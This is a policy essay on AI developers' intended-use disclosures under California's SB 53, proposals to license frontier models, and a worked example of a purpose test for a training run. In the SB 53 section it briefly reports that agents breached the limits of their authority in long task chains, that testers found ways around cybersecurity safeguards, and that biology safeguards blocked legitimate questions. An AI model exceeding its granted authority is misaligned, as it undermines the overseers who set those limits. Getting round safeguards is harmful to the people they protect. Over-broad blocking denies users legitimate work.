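The law also sets no standard for a good answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that the bill prescribed no standards for any of its disclosures. Developers can meet the duty in a system card or model card, the report on a model's abilities and safety tests that large companies usually publish at release. They may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets if they describe and justify them.

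The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks, but not statements about a model's benefits. A company could announce a model for cancer research and sell it mainly for writing advertisements without violating the ban, although general consumer protection law might still apply. Legislators cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

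The law's definitions also make a narrow answer unlikely, because they cover only models that are designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

### What the companies wrote

One way to judge an entry is to try to name a use or design choice that it rules out. Boilerplate doesn't rule out any, but the county's statement about fire engines rules out a bridge too weak to carry them.

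OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August 2026 update to the models behind ChatGPT, states in a footnote that people should use the model "in accordance with OpenAI's Usage Policies, Service Terms, and Terms of Use". The footnote is attached to a sentence about how the company compares test scores.

This does rule out some uses, because the policies prohibit various harmful activities. Such policies can also affect a model's design. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers often remove material related to prohibited requests from their training data. OpenAI removed some erotic content before training GPT-4, and then trained the model to refuse certain requests. But the same policies apply to all of OpenAI's services. The footnote would be equally true of a smaller or much less capable model, so it gives no reason for building this one.

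Google's model cards have an entry headed "Benefit and Intended Usage". In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) described the model as "well-suited for users, developers, and enterprises". Its examples were coding, business processes lasting several weeks, and agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. The three groups seem to cover every possible customer, and the words "some use cases include" leave the list of uses open.

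Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) repeated the sentence with only the model's name changed, although Google had improved the model's coding and made it use less text to reach an answer. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) added "complex video reasoning" to the examples, to match a new feature, and shortened the phrase about business processes.

The addition gives the 3.7 entry some content, because it excludes models that cannot process video. But someone reading only the intended-use entry would miss the larger improvement, which was in software. The new model scored 65.3 percent on a test of long software projects, up from 48.6 percent, and 85.4 percent on a test of understanding long videos, up from 84.2 percent. The video test may not capture the new feature well.

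The limits on use are harder to find. For acceptable uses of 3.7 Flash, Google refers readers to the card for 3.6, which refers them to the card for 3.5, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Google wrote more about a larger model in February. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) recommends that model for applications that need agentic performance, advanced coding, algorithmic development, or the ability to handle long documents and several kinds of media. This describes the model's strengths fairly but excludes no use.

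Anthropic (2026) gives each model a short description on its Transparency Hub and, under "Acceptable Uses", refers readers to its usage policy. It describes Claude Opus 5.5 as its "new leading model", with large improvements on testers' most complex work, and Claude Haiku 5.5 as a small, fast model "built for high-volume work like summarization, subagents, and browser use". (A subagent is a model that does part of a job for another model.) The Haiku description passes half of the test, because a slow or expensive model would not suit high-volume work. An engineer could use it to settle a design argument, which would be difficult with the Opus description.

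These entries are a sample and do not cover each company's newest and strongest model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, for example, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October. Some of the entries may be voluntary, because it is uncertain whether every model here exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The hub also summarizes longer system cards. The sample shows what three large developers considered an adequate entry in 2026, but it does not show that they never write better ones.

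OpenAI describes its models more fully elsewhere. Its *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for software developers, recommends the model for complex reasoning, coding, computer use, research and creating documents. The Astra system card uses broader marketing language. It introduces OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run on the model, as "built to handle everything", which is too broad to exclude any use or design choice.

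### Could they have said more?

Elsewhere in the cards, the companies report at length on what each new model does better than the last. This weakens the best defense of a broad entry on intended use, which is that the developer had nothing more specific to say.

In health, for example, OpenAI tested its two August models on HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks based on how clinicians use chatbots. The larger model scored 54.0 out of 100, compared with 38.4 for the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. It also made about 60 percent fewer factual errors on sets of difficult questions, including one on medicine, law and finance. OpenAI said it hoped the gains would give more people access to trustworthy health information.

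That is the start of a statement of need, because it names a task the old model did badly and measures the improvement. But the footnote on intended use does not mention health. Medical device law gives companies a reason to leave it out, just as it gives them a reason to put disclaimers on chatbots. A company can publish a measured medical benefit without listing medicine as an intended use, and companies may write vaguer entries when those entries have legal consequences.

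Google could have written a purpose statement for Gemini 3.7 Flash from its own results table. The model scored 43.6 percent on a test of production code quality, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (42.7) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (41.3). It also cost less than either, and would still cost less after its introductory price ended in December. The statement could have been "To write production code about as well as more expensive models, at a lower price." That would fit in the space Google used, rule out a larger, costlier design, and give customers a claim they could check.

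A skeptical reviewer could also use the same table. On a composite index of ability, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 each scored 57. Muse Spark would also become cheaper than Gemini when Google's introductory price ended. Someone applying a test of public need could ask what the new model added, and Google would have to point to particular tasks, such as software projects, where Gemini beat Muse Spark by about ten points. That answer might be good enough, but California's law doesn't require anyone to ask the question.

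Benchmark scores, like surrogate endpoints in drug trials, do not measure the benefit directly, and the developer chooses which ones to publish. But they do show that the developer could have written a specific purpose statement.

### Which wording came from the law

Some of the wording in these entries predates SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 29, 2025, according to California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an image generator released in May 2025, used the heading "Benefit and Intended Usage", as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* that August. Like later entries, the Deep Think entry gives a general description followed by a list of examples.

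Google's approach may have changed a little afterward. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) promised more information than earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses. Google said it hoped this would help developers build responsible applications. The card came out after SB 53 was signed but before it took effect, so the company may have been preparing for that law or for European rules, or it may have been trying to help developers, as it said.

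OpenAI's footnote is stronger evidence of the law's influence. Besides intended use, it gives OpenAI's website, a way to contact the company and a link to the supported languages, all of which are on California's list. These items are otherwise unrelated, so the footnote was probably written with the statute in mind. If so, the law's effect on that card was to add a footnote of required disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, had noted that developers whose cards already disclosed the required information would comply without doing anything new.

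### Narrower models and restricted users

Some statements of intended use are much more specific. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. Google names the kinds of reasoning the model specializes in, including spatial reasoning and detecting whether a robot has completed a task. It also tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transportation, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property.

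This exclusion differs from those in a general usage policy. A hospital that wanted a robot to carry medicines would have a legitimate purpose, but Google rules out that use because the model is not reliable enough. Google built the model by adapting Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model whose own entry excludes no uses, and became more specific when it did so for a single field.

| Model | What its maker says it is for | A use ruled out | A design choice ruled out |
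|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (August) | Anything company policies allow | Misuse, as for every OpenAI service | None particular to this model |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Coding, agentic work, long business processes | None | None clearly |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The same, with video reasoning | None | A model that cannot process video |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The most complex work | None in the description | None clearly |
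| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High-volume work such as summarizing | None in the description | A slow or expensive model |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Reasoning for robots | Safety-critical work, including healthcare | A model that cannot interpret its surroundings |

Developers also become more specific about who may use a model when they think it is dangerous. Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners and sold the public a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar plan to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also has a program for vetted defenders, so all three companies restrict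 access to their most capable cybersecurity tools.

Restrictions of this kind can exclude legitimate work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered a switch from Fable 5 to an older model. Anthropic later changed the safeguards to reduce these false alarms, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic limits the use of Fable 5 for work that could help rivals train frontier models. That restriction rules out a use, but it may protect the company's position as much as the public.

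The closest these documents come to requiring a stated purpose and need is a process that OpenAI applies to its customers. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company's models normally block some help with laboratory work that has both good and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. An organization with a legitimate need can apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI then checks the institution, reviews the proposed work and may grant access for that work only, with continued monitoring.

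OpenAI reviews the purpose of a biology institute that wants unrestricted answers, and it requires the institute to say more about that purpose than California requires OpenAI to say about the purpose of its model. The comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI is guarding against a particular misuse and can check a particular institution. But it weakens the claim that asking about purpose makes no sense for a general-purpose model, since OpenAI does ask, though only about the uses it considers most dangerous.

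### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act gives purpose more legal weight, but mainly for products that companies build on top of models. A system's intended purpose helps determine whether the law treats it as high-risk. Software sold for sorting job applications can be high-risk, for example, while the same software sold for sorting recipes might not be. The provider of a high-risk system must then assess and control the system's risks in light of that purpose. As with a drug's indication, the company's claim defines what the product is tested for, but the company does not have to show that anyone needs the product.

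Developers of general-purpose models have a lighter duty to keep documentation that includes the tasks they intend the model to perform. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these obligations, includes a form with a field for intended uses. As in California, developers do not have to show a need for the model or compare it with alternatives.

The EU and California differ mainly in who receives a developer's disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the EU requires developers to send them directly to regulators, while California requires developers to publish them. Regulators can ask follow-up questions more readily than readers of a website can. But outsiders cannot easily compare what companies tell European officials with what they publish in their public cards, so they can't tell whether regulators, who have legal powers and read the disclosures privately, get fuller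 answers.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. If more states adopt the same list of disclosures, developers will probably reuse the same entry in each state.

California's first official reports on how the law is working are due by January 1, 2027. According to the Assembly committee, the Office of Emergency Services will report on safety incidents, the attorney general on whistleblower disclosures, and the Department of Technology on whether to update the law's definitions. Nobody has to report on whether developers' intended-use entries were informative, so the state is unlikely to tell a developer that its entry is poor.

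### A law about risk

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly reply that this criticism judges the law by a goal it was not written to achieve. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. A year later, Singer, Bateman and colleagues explained that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait, so the law is designed to produce more information about the risks first. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it.

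On that view, the sections on dangerous capabilities are the ones that matter, and they are far longer. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash has about thirty words on intended use, followed by results on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. OpenAI describes a month of testing by outside specialists, and admits that Britain's AI Security Institute found ways around its cybersecurity safeguards in every round. The companies make specific and sometimes embarrassing disclosures about these risks but say much less about purpose in the same documents, which suggests that the difference comes from what readers and regulators press them on.

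Critics who want a stronger law mostly want it to be stronger on safety. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, quotes the warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" from the expert report on which legislators based the bill. That warning supports checking and enforcing what companies disclose about danger, but it does not imply that companies should have to justify building a model.

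The defense is right about the law's aim, but use and risk are less separate than it implies. Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI put the same model into dots, agents that work for long periods without supervision, and added an appendix of new tests to the system card. One test gave an agent a series of related tasks while the limits of its authority changed. OpenAI flagged moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6 percent of cases when five tasks separated the first from the last, and in 19.7 percent when ten did. None of the breaches was severe.

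Those two results came from the same model on jobs of different lengths. OpenAI ran the tests and published them, but the statute requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, and putting an unmodified model to a new use probably would not count. If an intended-use entry named long, unsupervised work, officials would know which risks to ask about and have grounds to ask again when the use changed.

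## Proposals to license frontier models, and what they ask about purpose

A licensing system, unlike California's disclosure law, would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Most proposals would have officials decide based only on the model's danger. The campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring some developers to declare a purpose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, calls for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. None of the main proposals would require a developer to show that anyone needs the model.

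### Licenses that depend on safety

In 2023 a framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office called for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report harmful incidents. Later bills also focused on danger. According to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, one would have set up an office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment. Another, which Blumenthal wrote with Sen. Josh Hawley in 2025, would have made the Energy Department responsible for approval, Biometric Update reported.

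Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a licensing system could grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. As models became more dangerous, regulators would also require a risk assessment, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its plans for testing. Eventually a company might need approval before starting to train. Regulators could check the model again at release and require more tests or safeguards. Companies that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate the chips needed for frontier training.

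Belfield compares this approval to the kind that regulators give for certain high-risk biological experiments. US reviewers of pathogen research also asked whether the benefits justified the risks, but Belfield's proposal does not include that question. Belfield argues that a risk assessment would add little work, because companies already plan these expensive runs carefully. A purpose statement would probably add little work too, since a company about to pay for such a run has presumably told its investors what it expects to gain.

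Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Developers would have to test each model and publish a summary of the results for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development (Anthropic, 2026). The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

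*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set minimum safety standards and send examiners to check that developers meet them. Every developer's safety framework would have to address five risks, including weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. If a developer and the government disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the dispute. The plan has no test of purpose or benefit, but it would require developers to report on one use of AI, the automation of their own AI research. These confidential quarterly reports would cover how far the automation had gone, including the share of computing power that went to autonomous work.

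Other proposals also focus on danger. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let regulators slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model depending on how severe the threat is, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, 2026, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy a system, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

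A safety review also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as the center's capacity allowed. A purpose test would strain that capacity further, because the agency would need people who could judge claims about medicine or software as well as experts on weapons and hacking.

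In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He recalls that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He thinks this was a mistake because the choices of developers and governments affect the risk, so how to build AI matters as well as whether to build it. He gives this as a reason for concentrating on safety. The proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

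Amodei's argument is a good reason to regulate how companies build models. But even if careful work cuts a model's risk by 90%, someone still has to decide whether the model is worth the remaining risk.

### ControlAI's declared purpose

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a US commission with members from both parties, which would issue three kinds of license:

- A training license would cover models above 10^25 operations. The developer would submit a plan for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model for its intended use, including how to shut it down.
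- A compute license would cover large data centers, which would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- An application license would cover anyone building a product on a licensed model. The applicant would declare the purposes and sectors for which people would use the model.

The third license is meant to close a loophole in regulation by sector. Some members of Congress want the health regulator to oversee medical AI, the financial regulators to oversee AI in banking, and so on. ControlAI worries that a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. For example, a company could present its model as a tutor for schoolchildren, and education officials could approve it after checking that it teaches arithmetic well. The same model might advise on drug doses and chemistry, but no medical or chemical regulator would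 have examined it. If the company had to declare the model's purpose, officials could see that a medical product built on it went beyond what the company had applied for.

The declaration would discourage vague answers better than most purpose statements do. The plan doesn't limit how many purposes an applicant may list, but the applicant would need approval from the regulator of each relevant sector, so a broad declaration would mean more reviews. The extra reviews would also give companies a reason to leave purposes out, so the regulator would have to watch for undeclared uses.

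The plan's second weakness is that the commission would automatically approve a new application that closely resembled a licensed one and was not significantly more capable. A series of small changes could take a product far from the purpose originally reviewed, as has happened with medical devices.

The applicant also declares a purpose only when building on a model that already exists, so the declaration cannot affect the decision to train that model. The training license mentions intended use only as the context in which the developer must manage risk. In ControlAI's international version of the plan, the application license does not require applicants to declare a purpose. This suggests that the requirement was a response to an American argument about regulation by sector rather than a central part of the plan.

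### Bans with room for narrow AI

Some proposals would forbid the most powerful models instead of licensing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model far from the 2026 frontier, exceeded it about four times over.

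The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to more capable general models. Scher and colleagues would make explicit exceptions for safe AI built for a particular application, such as self-driving cars. Purpose therefore matters in this agreement mainly for separating narrow systems from general ones. A company working on self-driving cars would have to show that its system was narrow and safe, but not that it was needed. The agreement would treat a general model above the limit the same way whatever its stated purpose.

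The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The requirement for public support is closer to a test of need than anything in the licensing bills, since people could withhold support simply because they saw no point in the technology. But the letter doesn't specify how to measure public support, and the requirement applies to the whole technology, so a single developer could not meet it by writing a good application.

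In Congress, Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules for reviewing models. The stated aim of those reviews is safe and secure development.

### The FRONTIER Act and "anticipated benefits"

The main exception to the pattern is the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the other sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House then referred it to committee.

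The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a private organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill defines catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh it, considering how likely and how large each is.

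This is a real benefit test, similar to the third criterion for pathogen research and with the same gaps. The bill doesn't define a benefit or specify who must supply the evidence, and it doesn't require the private verifier's report to estimate benefits. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a license, so two verifiers could value the same model very differently.

In this comparison, the bill also counts only certain large disasters as risks, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's law. Any benefit might count, including small conveniences for hundreds of millions of users, but lost jobs and everyday fraud would not be weighed against it.

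The bill also doesn't specify whether to count only the benefit a model adds beyond what existing models provide. Suppose a new model would do $100 billion of good and carry an expected catastrophic loss of $30 billion. It would pass easily on those figures. But if an existing model already provides $90 billion of that good, the new one adds only $10 billion of benefit against an expected loss of $30 billion. A careful verifier might notice this, but the wording would allow them to count the full $100 billion.

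A poor result would not stop a model by itself. The verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer must explain what it will do about them. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill does not mention benefits at that stage, so the Secretary could not stop a model just because it was of little use. A large benefit could, however, help a risky model get a good report.

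Three other provisions of the FRONTIER Act bear on stated purpose. Before developing a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement with the Commerce Department, but it would need to list only names, addresses, owners and contacts. At release, a developer would have to publish the model's intended use, as California's law also requires. The bill goes further than California's law by forbidding knowingly false statements about intended use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, though it would not penalize vague ones. Finally, the Secretary could suspend a model for particular purposes only, for example by stopping its use in virology but not in programming.

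| Proposal | What a developer must show | Who decides | Role of purpose or benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | That training and release are acceptably safe | A government regulator | None |
| ControlAI (US version) | A plan for managing risk | A commission with members from both parties | Product builders declare purposes and sectors |
| Scher and colleagues | That training stays below a limit and uses approved methods | A coalition led by the US and China | Exceptions for safe, narrow applications |
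| ARI | That safeguards meet federal standards | Government examiners, with courts reviewing emergency orders | None, apart from reports on automated AI research |
| FRONTIER Act | That safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | Private verifiers, then the Secretary of Commerce | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |

### The government's informal reviews in 2026

While Congress considered these bills, the Trump administration began to influence releases without a licensing law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes how this happened. On June 2 the president signed an order on frontier models that disclaimed any power to create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access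 to them. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In early July the administration cleared a broad release. It reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such cases in early August but did not publish it.

The think tank mainly complains that outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. It warns that a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while a favored competitor released its own. It presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. ARI, which wants strong federal powers over AI, similarly complains that the administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

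### Would a written purpose test limit officials?

A written test could limit this kind of discretion. If officials had to say which stated purpose they found inadequate, the developer could respond, and outsiders could compare decisions. A company that was refused would have evidence of favoritism if a competitor's model passed with the same purpose. Under the informal system, OpenAI could announce that the government had asked for a limited release, but neither its customers nor its competitors could check the decision against a rule.

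But most of this protection comes from making officials write down and defend their reasons, which a risk test can also require. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to state the facts behind a final order and the conditions for lifting it, publish the order, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

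A test of need would probably give officials more discretion even with these protections. An official who claims that a model can help someone build a weapon has to produce evidence, and the developer can run the same tests. But tests can't refute a judgment that the country has enough chatbots, and courts generally defer to such judgments if the agency gives a plausible reason. Officials could then more easily defend the favoritism that the Center for American Progress fears, by saying that a favored company's model already met the need. Norway's undefined standard let its regulator take on new aims for decades. Most doctors trusted the Norwegian officials, whereas American officials reviewing AI in 2026 have no comparable trust.

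A milder test, in which the developer chooses the purpose and officials check whether the model fits it, would reduce this danger because officials could not refuse a model for having a purpose they disliked. They could still call one company's statement too vague while accepting the same wording from another, so the law would need to define how specific a statement must be.

### The First Amendment

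In the United States, a purpose-and-need rule would raise two constitutional questions. Requiring a company to write a statement compels speech, and requiring permission before release may be a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before anyone hears it.

Supporters can answer compelled-speech objections with *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let the government require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. Companies already have to disclose a great deal about drugs and securities. A model's intended uses seem to be the same sort of information, particularly when the developer chooses the wording.

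Opponents can cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. It required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said made them give their views on controversial subjects. A statement of need might have the same problem if a company had to say whether society needs a more powerful model, since that is a disputed public question. Saying that it expects people to use the model for coding would only state a fact about its plans. A legislature could reduce the risk by asking for a measurable shortfall, such as tasks that existing models fail, and by having companies send the statement to a regulator instead of publishing it.

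Whether a license would be a prior restraint depends partly on whether a model is speech. Mark and Scher discuss *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a government license to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people can read, as expression. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which only a machine can use. They caution that *Bernstein* is not binding and that it concerned academic work. They also think the amendment likely protects text that people create with a model, so a company could argue that blocking the model restricts its users' speech.

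Even then, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow licensing, because they would treat it as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. ARI's emergency orders fit this model well, since the government would have to go to court within three days. The FRONTIER Act fits less well. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at a hearing inside the department, but courts generally could not review a first order until a final one replaced it.

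Restrictions on research would be much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would presume that a system for classifying AI research is unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The research limits in the draft superintelligence agreement could meet the same objection in American courts. Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could license models, which casts doubt on the informal reviews of 2026.

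A purpose test would make any license harder to defend, because officials would be judging what people want to say or do with a model as well as what it can do. Officials could refuse to license a model because it can design a virus, which is a judgment about danger, but refusing one because its main purpose is political satire would be censorship. A need test is also vague. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that let a city refuse a parade permit for reasons as broad as public welfare or convenience, and required "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for licensing speech. If courts treated frontier models as speech, a license that depended on public need would have great difficulty meeting that requirement.

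## A purpose statement for a frontier training run, worked through

No bill now in Congress would make a developer justify a training run by its purpose, so this example is invented. Larkfield, an AI company, sells one general-purpose model and wants to start training a larger one in March, using 3 × 10^26 operations and about $2 billion. The law in the example requires Larkfield to file a statement of purpose and need first. A reviewer may refuse the run if a less risky alternative would achieve the purpose.

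The reviewer considers four alternatives. Customers could use an existing model. Larkfield could train smaller or specialized models, or it could wait a year. The fourth alternative is that nobody trains a model, and people meet the need in some other way or leave it unmet.

### Three statements for the same run

Larkfield's first draft is "to build the most capable general model". Real companies have described their aims in similar terms. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) quotes DeepMind's mission "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

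This wording rules out every alternative. Existing models don't qualify because the new one has to beat them. A specialized model isn't general, and a smaller one would probably not be the most capable. If Larkfield waits a year, its rivals will have moved ahead and it will need an even larger run. The draft also gives the reviewer nothing to weigh, because it leaves out what anyone would do with the extra ability. If five companies filed the same statement, at most one could succeed, and all five could file it again the next year.

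The reviewer sends it back, and Larkfield revises it to read, "to raise the share of long software projects that our model completes correctly from 50 to 70 percent, and the share of laboratory data sets that it analyzes correctly from 30 to 50 percent". Anyone with the right test questions can check whether the finished model meets these targets, and the statement no longer rules out every alternative. A rival's model already completes 72 percent of the software projects but analyzes only 35 percent of the data sets correctly, so it is not a complete substitute. Two specialized models, trained with a tenth of the computing power, would probably reach both targets.

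Larkfield could also meet its targets by waiting. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, Larkfield could reach its targets the following March for about $200 million, though its customers would go a year without the better results.

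Larkfield could exclude the two specialized models by insisting on a single model, much as the Army Corps once insisted on a single water source for two Illinois communities. A better argument is that customers would also use the new model to study, write letters and ask about their health, none of which is in the statement. Larkfield could list thirty tasks with a target for each, and one general model might then be cheaper than thirty narrow ones. That would be an honest case for generality, but it would still omit most later uses, and the reviewer would have thirty claims to check.

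Under the strictest version of the law, the reviewer decides what the country needs. If the reviewer decides that it most lacks reliable diagnosis in rural clinics, Larkfield's run looks unnecessary, because more nurses or an existing model with some extra training might provide that. A different reviewer might decide that the country needs a model at least as good as any foreign one, and approve the same run immediately. The result depends mainly on which need the reviewer picks. Choosing between clinics and national competitiveness is industrial policy, which legislatures usually decide through budgets.

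| Alternative | "Most capable general model" | Named tasks and amounts | Better rural diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an existing model | Excluded | Excluded, since it misses the laboratory target | Survives if accurate enough |
| Train smaller or specialized models | Excluded | Survives | Survives |
| Wait a year | Excluded | Survives unless there is a deadline | Depends on the urgency |
| Train nothing | Excluded | Excluded | Survives if clinics can hire nurses |

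### Release and internal use

By the time Larkfield asks to release the model, it has already spent the $2 billion, and its alternatives are different from those it had before training. It could keep the model for its own staff, sell it only to certain customers, or release a smaller version. The purpose "to give everyone the most capable model" excludes all three. If the purpose is better software and laboratory analysis, selling to software companies and laboratories would be enough, and Larkfield would have to explain why the public also needs access. If the reviewer defines the need, the reviewer could give the model to clinics and deny it to advertisers. Refusing release is also harder at this stage. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre warns of "enormous pressure" to use or deploy a system once someone has developed it at great cost.

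Internal use raises a different problem, because Larkfield's engineers may want the model mainly to help build its successor. When OpenAI (2026) announced a mathematical result in May, it said AI was about to take a serious role in creative research, "most importantly AI research itself". Larkfield could make a measurable claim about this use, such as cutting the average training experiment from ten days to four, and the model might well achieve it. But faster experiments are worth only as much as the models they lead to, and Larkfield has not yet made a case for the next one. It could go on indefinitely justifying each model as a step toward the next. The law could count only benefits that don't depend on a successor, such as finding faults in the company's safeguards, but that would ignore the use Larkfield cares about most.

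### Whether anyone could have foreseen the benefits

Opponents argue that nobody can predict what a general technology will be good for. OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is a good test of that claim because the company published the dates. It began training an internal model on August 28, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Within weeks the model had solved more than 100 open problems. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, open for about 90 years, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

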